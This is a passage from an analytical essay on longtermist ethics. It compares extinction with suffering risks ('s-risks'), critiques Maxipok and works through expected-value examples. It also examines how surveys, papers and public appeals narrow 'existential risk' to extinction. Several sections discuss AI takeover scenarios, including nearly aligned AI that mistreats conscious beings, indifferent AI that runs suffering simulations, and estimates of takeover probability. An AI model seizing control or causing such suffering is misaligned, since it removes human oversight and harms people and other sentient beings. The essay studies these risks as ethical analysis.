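Another defence of Maxipok is that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects, because the effects of everything else fade over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, by making exact copies of itself and checking them against stored originals, and that whoever first settles a star system may be able to hold it forever. They add that if only extinction had permanent effects, the rule should be to maximise the chance that human-originating civilisation survives.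 This rule would give no priority to making AI safe, because an AI that killed every human would continue that civilisation. So replacing the goal of reducing existential risk with the goal of survival alone can overturn someone's priorities even if they aren't reasoning about suffering.

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum summary of *Against Maxipok* thought it argued against too strong a version of Maxipok. One said that a heuristic can't be false and should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other heuristics. This commenter proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most permanent changes that lead away from the best futures leave us with less than 10% of the value we could have had, and so are themselves existential catastrophes. They also saw "a bit of a motte-and-bailey" in how the paper refutes an extreme version of Maxipok and then recommends an alternative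 without showing that it would do better. Another commenter thought Maxipok was easier to coordinate around, because rival governments might agree not to end the world but would struggle to agree on which values should become permanent.

These are fair points about how useful the rule is in practice, but they don't solve the problem of hellish futures. Under the weaker Dichotomy, a future with 9% of the attainable value, an empty universe and a universe of agony all count as the same kind of failure.

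### When some catastrophes are worse than others

MacAskill and Assadi's formula has the same limit. With the numbers from the worked example, it gives the refuge an impact of 0.0195 × 100 = 1.95 and the second project an impact of 0, on either moral view. The second project scores 0 because it changes only which catastrophe we can expect, not the chance of avoiding catastrophe or the value of the futures that avoid it.

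To include this, let *D* be the expected value of the future given that an existential catastrophe happens. The complete expression is

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b)(*K*_b − *D*_b) + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b) + (1 − *P*ₓ)(*D*ₓ − *D*_b).

The change to the first term makes little substantive difference. The value of avoiding a catastrophe is now the difference in value between a good future and a typical catastrophe, but the paper's diagram already measures value relative to a guaranteed catastrophe. The last term is the important addition because it measures how much less bad an action makes the catastrophes that still happen. It is zero if all catastrophes are equally bad or if the action doesn't change the mix of catastrophes.

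In the worked example, one catastrophe in ten is hellish, so *D*_b is −10 on the symmetric view and −500 on the suffering-focused view. The second project halves the share of catastrophes that are hellish, so *D*ₓ is −5 on the symmetric view and −250 on the suffering-focused view. The project's entire value comes from the last term, which is 0.2 × 5 = 1 on the symmetric view and 0.2 × 250 = 50 on the suffering-focused view.

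The refuge prevents only extinctions, so it raises the hellish share from 10% to about 11.4%. On the suffering-focused view, the refuge's first term is 0.0195 × 600, or about 11.7, and its last term is about −12.2, for a total of −0.49. The third project keeps the share at 10%, so its last term is zero and its value on the same view is 0.02 × 600 = 12.

Forethought's *Against Maxipok* describes an existential catastrophe as one that makes the future "roughly as bad as human extinction". If every existential catastrophe were like this, the last term would disappear. But MacAskill and Assadi also discuss futures far worse than extinction. They note that some future actors may try to maximise the bad, and that the best action "could involve making some very-bad trajectories somewhat less bad". If the trajectory remained a catastrophe, the value of such an action would fall entirely in the last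 term, and none of it would count as existential impact or trajectory impact.

They also offer a thought experiment in which an existential catastrophe is certain. All the resources of the solar system are about to go towards supporting a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. A decision-maker could create a technology that would either end civilisation painlessly before this begins or make the hell ten times as large. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. (The paper's wording puts the 10% limit on the painless ending instead, which must be a slip.) The odds are irrelevant to someone applying Maxipok, since neither choice has any chance of an OK outcome.

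MacAskill and Assadi use the case to show that badness has no lower limit, even if goodness has an upper one. Suppose a future with a hundred billion wonderfully happy people is nearly as good as things can get, so that filling more star systems with happiness adds almost nothing, while filling them with misery makes things proportionally worse. About 10²² star systems are within reach, so the worst future would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best one is good. If the worst future had a probability greater than about one in 10²², the expected value of human survival would be negative. This view doesn't require giving an hour of suffering more weight than an hour of happiness in an ordinary life. MacAskill and Assadi regard the result as a reason to doubt that capping value can rescue Maxipok.

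One Forum commenter thought it very unlikely that vast numbers of people would have lives worse than death if they were able to end them, except where somebody deliberately created suffering to threaten altruists. This argument hardly applies to animals, or to software that can suffer but can't switch itself off. Daniel argued that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, because they depend on the same technologies and don't require anyone to be malicious. For example, the first artificial minds might be "voiceless", unable to tell us that they were suffering. But he gave no numerical estimate, and the 2% in the example is no better supported.

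### Projects that affect the two risks differently

Daniel's talk describes real counterparts to the first two projects. He shares the assumption behind the refuge, saying that building disaster shelters or preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone may make extinction less likely but, to a first approximation, doesn't change how the future goes if humans survive.

For the opposite case, he imagines ensuring that a superintelligent AI shuts down by default after 1,000 years. This would do little to prevent extinction, because the shutdown would come far too late if the AI had already killed everyone. But it would prevent suffering that would otherwise last for billions of years.

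Daniel calls this a toy example, and it differs somewhat from the second project. The shutdown might free the survivors if the AI had enslaved humanity, which would be better than extinction, but it might also end a good future if the AI had been running one. A lot of suffering can also happen in 1,000 years. Still, the shutdown would get little credit under a purely narrow accounting, because it comes after humans have lost control.

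A more practical and more disputed case concerns how well AI systems share human values. People who work on suffering risks have argued that an AI whose goals are close to ours but slightly wrong could be worse than one that is indifferent to us. They call this a "near miss", and the flipped sign that Yudkowsky warned about is an extreme version. An indifferent AI might kill everyone and use the matter for something that can't feel. A nearly aligned AI is more likely to keep conscious beings around, because its goals refer to them, and could then get something important about their welfare wrong.

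Suppose a research programme makes an indifferent AI that leaves an empty universe 10 percentage points less likely. A good future becomes 9.5 points more likely, and a near miss as bad as the hellish future above becomes 0.5 points more likely. The gain is 9.5 − 0.5 = 9 on the symmetric view and 9.5 − (50 × 0.5) = −15.5 on the suffering-focused one. If the programme instead added 9.9 points to the good future and only 0.1 to the near miss, it would be beneficial on both views, since the suffering-focused gain would be 9.9 − (50 × 0.1) = 4.9. So the argument mainly supports making alignment thorough, or designing systems whose errors are unlikely to cause suffering.

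The near-miss argument also depends on indifferent AI being relatively harmless, which Daniel gave reasons to doubt. An AI built to make paperclips might run simulations of conscious beings to learn about production or to predict whether aliens will interfere. It might also create "worker" programs that learn through something like pain. If the indifferent AI's future is bad enough, replacing it with a mixture of good futures and near misses could be better even on a strongly suffering-focused view. Nobody has reliable estimates of how much suffering either kind of AI would cause, so the near-miss argument is a reason to choose research projects carefully but not to conclude that alignment work in general does harm.

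### Whether reducing extinction risk is good

An essay from the Sentience Institute points out that prioritizing extinction risk depends on the assumption that human survival and expansion into space have a highly positive expected value. In the worked example, this assumption holds on the symmetric view, where the futures in which humanity survives are worth about 95 on average, but not on the suffering-focused view, where they are worth about −24.

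Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, defend the assumption, but they don't find it obvious. They begin by imagining that today's world simply spreads into space. Most people seem to consider their lives worth living, while most farmed animals probably have lives that are not, and there are somewhere between 100 million and 10 billion times as many insects and spiders as humans. In their model, this future is good if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons. If each counts in proportion to the square root of that number, it is bad. (With the square root, a being with 10,000 times as many neurons as another counts only 100 times as much.)

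A more optimistic argument is that powerful future agents who get what they want should create more value than disvalue. They will probably care about some of the things we would value after careful reflection, or about things we are neutral towards, and they are very unlikely to want exactly the things we consider bad.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that this may not satisfy someone who cares far more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness, since a larger population can contain more suffering even if its members are happier on average. But they add that the universe may not stay empty if humanity dies out. Aliens, or an uncontrolled AI that humans leave behind, might settle it and treat other beings worse than we would. Humans might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that efforts to reduce extinction risk are positive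 on most consequentialist views, ranging from neutral on some to extremely positive on others.

In their own response, Pilz, Bergman and colleagues recommend DiGiovanni's long critique of the paper. The critique begins with ethics. If enough happiness can always make up for suffering, a world of wonderfully happy people is worse than some world with a vast number of tormented people and even more whose lives are barely worth living. DiGiovanni finds this harder to accept than the idea that some suffering is too terrible for any amount of happiness to outweigh. On that second view, the future could be bad even if most people in it were happy.

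The critique also answers the argument from what future people will want. Many people think a really good future needs a combination of things, such as pleasure, freedom, knowledge, friendship and variety. Intense pain is bad on its own. If a good future does need such a combination, most imperfect futures could contain plenty of suffering but little of what makes a future good. This is a problem for the optimistic argument even without a suffering-focused view, although people who value happiness for its own sake can reject that premise.

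DiGiovanni's reply about who else might settle space rests on a calculation. Suppose human expansion would cause 1 unit of harm. If humanity dies out, others expand instead with probability *p* and cause *x* units, so the expected harm is *px*. Human survival therefore leads to less expected harm only if *x* is greater than 1/*p*. If there is a 25% chance that others would settle the same space, they would have to cause more than four times as much harm as we would. They would probably also arrive much later and reach fewer places. DiGiovanni very tentatively guesses that an unaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would.

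On relieving suffering elsewhere, Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that humanity would prevent more suffering than it caused. They assume that future agents will put 40 times as many resources into altruistic aims as into directly opposed ones. DiGiovanni thinks a ratio of 10 to 1 is the most one can justify, which is enough to reverse their conclusion. Because the answer depends so heavily on this one guess, we shouldn't put much trust in either estimate.

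The authors disagree less than this may suggest. Brauner and Grosse-Holz allow that the value of reducing extinction risk is close to neutral on some views, and DiGiovanni argues that it is not robustly positive, not that it is certainly negative. DiGiovanni also gives several reasons not to increase extinction risk deliberately. Doing so would discredit the effort to reduce suffering, betray people with other values, and risk causing catastrophes short of extinction that leave the survivors crueller. Uncertainty about which moral view is correct is another reason against it.

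### Option value

Another reason to prevent extinction is that it keeps our options open. If humanity survives and later discovers that its future would be bad, it can still change course, but extinction can't be reversed. Bostrom argues that we may be badly confused about what is valuable, and should therefore preserve and improve our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. He thinks survival alone isn't enough, and that our descendants would also need to be wiser, coordinate better and have uncorrupted values.

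In the worked example, option value would be decisive if people could leave any hellish future as soon as they recognised it. The refuge would then be worth +1.95 on both views. But leaving requires people who recognise that something is wrong and are both able and willing to change it. In a permanent tyranny, the victims know that something is wrong but can't change it, and the rulers may not want to.

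Brauner and Grosse-Holz reject the option value argument, although it would have helped their case, because they think most of the expected harm in the future comes from scenarios in which indifferent or malicious agents are in control. Those agents would make worse decisions than we could make now. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*, agrees that the option value of preventing extinction is "neither clearly positive, nor big". A Forum post states the objection in its title, *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*. The post recommends putting some resources into improving the future in case humanity survives, and says that its argument is not a reason to increase extinction risk.

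The objection reduces option value but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. A future can be bad because people made an honest mistake about which beings can suffer, and they might change their minds. On the suffering-focused view, the refuge would be worth building only if a little over one in five of the hellish futures could be escaped this way, which would raise the average value of those futures from −5,000 to just above −4,000. That is more plausible if the suffering comes from ignorance than if it comes from cruelty or conflict.

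### Work that reduces both risks

A lot of work may reduce both risks, as the third project does. Daniel believes that some research on AI safety and AI policy already does this. He also suggests strengthening international cooperation, because rivals who compete for resources can cause great suffering even if none of them wants it. Fewer conflicts would presumably also reduce the danger of extinction through war.

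Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a similar case from the other direction, arguing that efforts to prevent extinction often promote peace and global coordination and reduce the risk of lesser disasters that could put the survivors' civilisation on a worse path. Even small side effects of this kind could matter a lot to a suffering-focused donor. In the worked example, the refuge does 0.49 units of harm on that view. If the programme that built it also moved a hundredth of a percentage point of probability from the hellish future to extinction, perhaps by getting rival governments to work together, that would do 0.5 units of good and make the refuge slightly beneficial overall. A side effect of the same size in the other direction would roughly double the harm.

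DiGiovanni accepts that coordination is valuable but argues that someone who wants more of it can promote it directly, and that projects chosen for their effect on extinction may not be the best way to get it. DiGiovanni also finds a possible motte and bailey in the argument about lesser disasters. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that nuclear war or a pandemic is far more likely to kill many people than to kill everyone, so preventing these disasters has benefits even for people who don't think extinction is so bad. But many longtermists cite the same fact as a reason to concentrate on other dangers, especially AI, that are more likely to kill everyone. They can't use the lesser disasters to win support for extinction work in general if they then put their money elsewhere because those disasters are less likely to cause extinction.

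People can also support the same project for different reasons. On the symmetric view, 2 of the 2.2 units gained by the third project come from making a good future more likely. On the suffering-focused view, 10 of the 12 units come from making a hellish one less likely. Both donors would fund it, but they would want to change it in different ways. The first might add a shelter, and the second might add research on how AI systems could bargain without threatening to cause suffering. Daniel warned that a given piece of AI safety work may be much more relevant to one risk than to the other. He noted that most existing work had not been designed with s-risks in mind.

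## Whether "existential risk" narrows in practice

The commenter who objected to Lifland in 2022 thought that most people who talk about x-risks mean only extinction or permanent disempowerment. We can check this claim about usage against the definitions people give, the examples they choose, the questions they put in surveys and the work they support.

Narrowing "existential risk" is suspect when it is unmarked, as when someone presents a figure, an example or a project under the broad name although it concerns only part of what the name covers. A writer misleads nobody by saying "extinction" and meaning it, or by defining existential risk broadly and then stating that she will discuss only extinction. The relevant test is therefore whether a reader could tell that a text leaves out the hellish futures.

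### What people in the field have noticed

Bostrom wrote in 2013 that most discussion of existential risk up to then had "focused exclusively" on human extinction, the first of his four classes. In the same paper, he reported that people who had examined the issue typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%. Most of them may have been thinking only about extinction, in which case these were estimates of extinction risk, but the paper doesn't make clear whether that was so.

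Daniel remarked in passing in 2017 that he had seen people equate the two terms. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's text of the talk, he was arguing that s-risks get much less attention than extinction risks, and he gave no examples of the confusion. He represented what was, as far as he knew, the only effective-altruist organisation that explicitly focused on s-risks, so he was well placed to notice the confusion but also had an interest in complaining about it.

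A more recent post, *Levels of Doom* (2025), leaves out futures worse than extinction, even though it was written to stop people from conflating different outcomes. It warns that "doom" can mean either disempowerment or extinction. It describes a motte and bailey in which someone worried about extinction argues about "existential risk", meaning disempowerment or worse, and assumes that everyone will find disempowerment bad too. Some listeners don't, because they expect life under benevolent machines to be pleasant. The post sorts futures into eutopia (a good future in which humans keep their freedom to develop), disempowerment and extinction.

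### How institutions and scholars describe the subject

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge, has changed how it describes its subject. An early description, which survives in Idealist's *The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the existence of our entire species". By 2024, CSER's front page referred to risks of "human extinction or civilisational collapse". CSER's *About us*, in a copy from early 2025, has "existential risks" in the heading and lists reducing the risk of extinction or collapse as the first aim. CSER's current front page refers to "existential and global catastrophic risks" and explains neither term.

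The description has become broader, but it has never mentioned futures worse than extinction. It now includes collapse, even though a collapsed civilisation may recover and so fall outside Bostrom's definition. It still omits a case his definition covers, a civilisation that is hellish but does not collapse. Other organisations may also keep using the older wording. CSaP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a profile by another Cambridge body, still describes the centre as studying "human extinction-level risks".

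Newcomers do learn the term from descriptions like these. In one online discussion, someone quoted CSER's line about extinction and collapse and reasoned that, since "existential" has to do with being alive, an existential risk is a risk to being alive. They thought most people would understand this without a definition. They found "suffering risk" much more confusing, because the name doesn't indicate that the suffering has to be astronomical.

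Some scholars narrow the term openly. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risk, defines existential risk as the risk of events that would cause humanity to no longer exist, and adds that Bostrom defines it slightly differently. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), gives Bostrom's full definition and mentions that it covers irrecoverable collapse and some "more esoteric dystopian scenarios". He says he will consider only scenarios related to extinction, and may therefore use the two terms interchangeably.

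Even with a warning, an estimate of existential risk can be mistaken for an estimate of extinction risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts one paper's view that engineered diseases are extremely unlikely to cause full human extinction with Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for the coming century. But Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, not extinction alone, so the two sources may disagree less than the comparison suggests.

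The field's history helps explain why people typically use extinction as the example. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, describe existential risk as total and irreversible "extinction or ruination", so they don't restrict it to extinction. But many of the precursors they trace are about the last human being. In Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), for instance, the narrator sees everyone else die, mostly of plague. H. G. Wells wrote an essay called "The Extinction of Man".

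Beard and Torres also distinguish three "waves" of modern research, which differ in how they define key terms. The first grew out of transhumanism (the hope of improving human beings through technology) and the second out of longtermism. The third focuses more on global systems and less on ethics. Researchers in the third wave are presumably less likely to ask whether some futures are worse than extinction, since that is largely an ethical question.

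### What survey questions count

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading conferences and journals. Almost all its questions were identical to those in earlier editions, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Answers can therefore be compared across years, but any ambiguity in the repeated questions remains.

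One of the 2023 questions asked how good or bad the outcome would be if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks, and the worst answer was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents gave that answer a probability of at least 10%. Another asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median response of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

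The table compares these wordings with a question about extinction alone. It assumes that AI brings about every outcome listed.

| Outcome | "Extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Extinction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies painlessly | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| AI kills everyone and fills space with suffering minds | Counted | Counted, as extinction | Counted, as extinction |
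| AI takes control and torments the survivors | Counted | Counted, as disempowerment | Missed |
| Humans stay in control and use AI to inflict vast suffering on animals or software | Depends on the respondent's values | Missed | Missed |
| AI rules forever and people live well | Probably not counted | Unclear | Not counted |

The first wording can include any hellish future, but the answers can't show whether respondents counted such futures. Someone who assigns 8% to extinction and 2% to a universe of agony will answer 10%, and so will someone who assigns 10% to extinction and nothing to agony. The example in brackets also prompts respondents to think of extinction. The second wording almost exactly matches the narrow sense of "existential risk".

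Organisers of other surveys have described the narrow question as one about existential risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put AI Impacts' wording, with a small addition, to people attending an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The paper attributes the large difference from the researchers' 5% partly to an audience that chose to attend, the added words and two years of progress in AI.

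A survey in February 2026 asked 59 attendees at a summit of leading figures in existential risk and AI safety for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The organisers reported the answers as estimates of existential risk, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Several respondents objected to combining the two outcomes in one question. One put extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment considerably more likely, but not necessarily bad. Another counted disempowerment only if few or none of our values survived. None of the six comments the organisers published on this question mentions a future full of suffering.

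The difference between the halves can be large. In a discussion of these results, one AI safety researcher put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with a colleague's estimate that about a quarter of takeovers would lead to literal extinction, meaning that every human dies within 300 years because of the takeover. That makes the chance of extinction from such a takeover about 0.35 × 0.25, or 9%. Someone who quoted his 35% as the risk of extinction would overstate that risk by a factor of four.

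Some forecasters have been asked only about extinction, even in projects named for existential risk. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, subject experts and skilled forecasters estimated the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the estimates ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. These estimates differ by a factor of almost 400,000 even though they concern a single kind of catastrophe, so clearer definitions would remove only a small part of the disagreement about the future.

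Forecasters can also ask about a bad future indirectly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) includes a question on how many of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian. A permanent tyranny might begin this way, and a question about extinction wouldn't cover it. But an authoritarian government in 2040 need not be permanent, and the forecast doesn't measure how much its subjects would suffer.

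### How figures lose their definitions

Most people see these numbers second-hand, often with the wording changed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that AI researchers gave a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4% within 100 years, although AI Impacts had asked them about extinction or similar disempowerment. It then lists a range of individual estimates, including 20% for Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and 10–25% for Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic.

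*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Bengio as giving a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Amodei as giving his figure for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Either description could apply to extinction, a lasting dictatorship or a disaster from which humanity recovers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns, just after its list, that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment, but a reader still can't tell which of these each number refers to.

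*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) contains a clearer case of unmarked narrowing. The main text describes "p(doom)", a popular abbreviation for the probability of doom, as the risk of human extinction from losing control of a superintelligent AI. A footnote to the same sentence quotes Wikipedia's definition, which refers to "existentially catastrophic outcomes". Readers who skip the footnote will take every p(doom) estimate as an estimate of extinction.

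A few extra words are enough to keep "existential risk" from narrowing to extinction. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey saw at least a 10% chance that AI would have consequences "as serious as human extinction", a phrase that can include outcomes other than extinction.

The narrowing happens in these four papers, but they are too few to establish how common it is. Brevity explains it at least as well as strategy does, since "extinction" is shorter than the phrase it replaces. None of the passages appeals to hellish futures, so they don't support the charge of a motte and bailey.

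### What public appeals ask people to prevent

If advocates recruited support by pointing to the worst futures, we might expect those futures to appear in their public appeals. The manifesto that Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists issued in 1955 comes close. It warned that hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and Beard and Torres quote its prediction that death would be sudden for only a minority, and for the majority "a slow torture of disease and disintegration". This suffering makes extinction more vivid, but it isn't a suffering risk because it ends when the last people die.

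The best-known recent appeal is a single sentence from 2023, signed by hundreds of prominent people, which calls for making the mitigation of "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories were honest about their narrow focus, since they named extinction and didn't use the word "existential". Critics can still dispute the probability, and ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that many leading researchers consider such outcomes highly unlikely.

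Later appeals have continued to focus on survival. In March 2024, researchers at CSER (2024) and their collaborators signed a statement of the field's goals and values under the heading "Essential Principles for Long-Term Survival". In November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposed a treaty and argued that avoiding extinction would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. Its evidence is less specific than its conclusion, because it moves from leaders' warnings of catastrophe to the need to avoid extinction. That step narrows a broad class of catastrophes to extinction without appealing to the fear of a universe filled with suffering.

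Teaching material has a similar emphasis. A handout on existential risk from the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's former institute at Oxford, describes humanity as precious and says we have a duty to preserve it "and its future prospects". That phrase could cover more than survival, but the example that follows is about extinction: if the Romans had developed nuclear weapons and ended humanity in a war, we would say they had made a terrible mistake.

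This evidence favours the view that advocates neglect suffering risks over the view that they exploit them. It isn't decisive, because the 2022 complaint was about people seeking support within their own small community. They might never mention s-risks in an open letter but still raise them with a sceptical colleague or donor, in conversations that leave few records.

### Research that keeps other bad futures in view

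Many people in the field write about more than extinction and disempowerment. Ord discusses dystopias, and MacAskill and Assadi discuss futures that avoid catastrophe but disappoint. Effective Thesis' *Existential and global catastrophic risks*, an advice page for students choosing research topics, includes "a drastic and terminal curbing" of humanity's potential alongside extinction. But like Bostrom's definition, that wording concerns only the loss of good things.

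Suffering risks also have a literature of their own. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which says it aims to address worst-case risks from advanced AI, lists 140 outputs from 2009 to 2026 on its *Research* page. That is a substantial body of work for a small field, but other researchers could still neglect the subject if they assume that the specialists will deal with it.

People at the 2026 summit had broader priorities than the question they answered about existential risk. The organisers asked whether the field should put more or less effort into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeover by humans using AI, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, with 43 of the 59 respondents wanting more effort. Work on making the future better scored +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI, the field's traditional concern, scored −0.14. The questionnaire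 also listed digital sentience, the possibility that software can have experiences, as a separate area.

These answers are opinions about what to add, not records of spending, so a low score may only mean that a problem already gets a lot of attention. One critic estimated that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and pointed out that the organisers had recommended memos arguing for more work on human takeover. Still, the answers are evidence against the claim that people who set priorities consider only extinction and loss of control to AI. Some of this broader agenda, particularly work on cruel dictatorships and on software that can suffer, could reduce s-risks.

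Spending would be better evidence, but it is hard to classify. Daniel counted some work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute as reducing s-risks, although neither organisation focused on them. Classifying grants by title would put all of that work under existential risk. A fairer count would classify each project by what it was likely to change, which is a matter of judgement.

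### A count of how people use the term

Nobody seems to have counted systematically how often writers use "existential risk" in each sense, though much of the necessary material exists. *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024) includes a chapter by Gorm Shackelford and colleagues on a bibliography of existential-risk research that they keep up to date with crowdsourcing and machine learning. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Jehn and colleagues' 2024 bibliometric analysis of research on global catastrophic risk. A study of usage could start with such a collection and add public appeals, introductory pages, survey reports and grant announcements.

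To test whether "existential risk" narrows in practice, two people would have to read each document independently and record how it defines the term, which examples it gives, what any probability refers to, which projects it recommends, and whether the author announces a change of scope. Searching for the words "existential" and "extinction" wouldn't be enough, because the same sentence can be honest or misleading depending on what the author said earlier. If the two readers often disagreed, that would be evidence that the term is unclear.

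A study could report the share of documents that define existential risk broadly, or not at all, and then discuss only extinction and disempowerment without telling the reader. A random sample of 400 documents would be enough to estimate this share to within about 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The study should report academic papers and public material separately, since a one-sentence appeal has no room for the definition a research article could include.

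To test the motte-and-bailey charge, the researchers would also need to compare documents from the same author or organisation, such as a fundraising page and the list of grants that followed. If hellish futures appeared regularly in the fundraising but hardly ever in the reasons for the grants, the charge would have real support. If they were rare in both, critics should instead accuse the organisations of neglecting them. If they appeared in both, with reasons for the weight they received, critics would have little to complain about in those organisations, whatever they called the risk.

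## How to present both without equivocation

Writers can make their own usage clearer without waiting for a study of usage. People have suggested dividing the category of existential risk, renaming it, grading the outcomes inside it, or dropping it. Each proposal makes some outcomes easier to see and others harder, so the best choice depends on the text's purpose.

### Naming the hellish part

The smallest change is to keep "existential risk" in its broad sense and give the worst futures their own name. Pablo suggested "hellish existential catastrophe" in the 2022 exchange because people with different moral views should arguably all want to prevent one. The EA Forum's *Hellish existential catastrophe*, a reference entry last edited in 2023, defines the term most fully, as a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential and also "creates negative value on an astronomical scale".

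The name covers only catastrophes that meet both conditions, so it leaves out suffering within an otherwise good future. On a symmetric view, it excludes a flourishing civilisation that spreads wild-animal suffering. On any view in which humanity can recover its potential, it also excludes an era of astronomical suffering that later ends. People who work on those cases still need the term "suffering risk".

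The condition about negative value is also ambiguous, because "negative value" can mean either the suffering alone or the balance of happiness and suffering. A permanent tyranny might contain 40 units of happiness and 30 of suffering, in a world that could have had 100 units of happiness and no suffering. If happiness and suffering count equally, its value is 10, so 90% of the attainable value is lost, but it is still better than an empty universe. It counts as hellish only if "negative value" means the suffering alone. Writers can avoid the ambiguity by adding "worse than an empty universe".

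This proposal has little downside, except that few readers will know the term. The EA Forum lists only four posts under it, one of which is an Italian translation of another. The new term also doesn't clear up confusion about the old one. The Forum's *Existential catastrophe* warns that people sometimes confuse existential catastrophe with human extinction, and anyone who keeps the broad label will have to keep correcting that mistake.

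### Saying "extinction" when extinction is meant

A critic of the term "existential risk" proposed on the EA Forum, partly for tactical reasons, that people say "extinction risk" when that is what they mean. Most moral views give some reason to prevent extinction, but failing to reach technological maturity is a disaster mainly in the eyes of people who want as many happy beings as possible to exist. If both are called existential risks, someone who doesn't share that aim may think the case for preventing extinction depends on it too. The critic overlooks strongly suffering-focused views, on which extinction may not be bad, but is probably right about most audiences.

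"Extinction" is short and familiar, but it doesn't specify what happens afterwards, so it applies both to an AI that leaves an empty universe and to one that kills everyone and then runs simulations full of suffering.

It also doesn't specify how people die. Akova's *Not all extinctions are equal* (2026) compares ten imagined extinctions by how much suffering they involve, whether people consented, whether anyone planned them, whether the decision was legitimate and whether humanity could come back. In one, everybody watches an asteroid approach and dies in agony. In another, the last people on a ruined Earth agree to die painlessly. Akova argues for putting more resources into preventing the worse kinds. The suffering in these examples ends with the last death, so even the worst of them involves far too little to count as a suffering risk.

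The main drawback of the narrower word is that it leaves out every disaster with survivors. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of an AI that takes control and creates a nearly worthless future, but conserves *Homo sapiens* as we have conserved giant pandas. A campaign against extinction can't claim to be preventing that outcome, or one in which humans survive in extreme suffering. If its work also reduces those risks, it has to mention them separately.

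### Separating the study of risk from ethics

Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the field into four areas instead of renaming it. "Extinction ethics" concerns how good or bad human extinction would be, and "existential ethics" concerns how good or bad different forms of society would be. The study of catastrophic risks covers what makes global catastrophes likely, and the study of extinction risks covers what makes human extinction likely. With this division, people who disagree about whether extinction is bad can still work on the same estimate of its probability. Cremer and Kemp think the usual definitions mix these subjects. They note that the media repeatedly report Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction.

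They also suggest that existential ethics could start by specifying dystopias that most theories of value would reject, which is easier than agreeing on humanity's potential. The universe of agony would be an obvious choice. But their scheme has no place for estimating how likely such a universe is, because the two empirical areas deal only with catastrophes and extinction. A fifth area, on what makes the agreed dystopias more or less likely, would fill this gap and keep the separation.

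Anyone choosing a policy has to consider the areas together. Cremer and Kemp discuss Bostrom's argument that humanity might need extreme, ubiquitous surveillance and policing to protect itself from existential threats, and they point out that an authoritarian state could take over such a system. An analyst who studied only extinction would report the benefit and miss the danger of a permanent tyranny. Cremer and Kemp accept that checking whether a protective measure is itself dangerous requires some existential ethics.

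### Looking for neutral terms

*Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* (Arepo, 2022) objects that the existing terms presuppose answers to moral questions. Under the broad definition, humanity could undergo an existential catastrophe by living happily on Earth until the sun dies. It would also be an existential catastrophe if everyone came to reject the view that a larger happy population is better. Arepo agrees that a larger happy population is better but doesn't want the terminology to assume it.

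The term "suffering catastrophe" has a similar fault, because on a sufficiently negative view it would cover a universe of happy people who occasionally feel sad about their ancestors. Arepo therefore recommends naming specific scenarios, such as the systematic oppression of animals, and stating one's population ethics when discussing s-risks.

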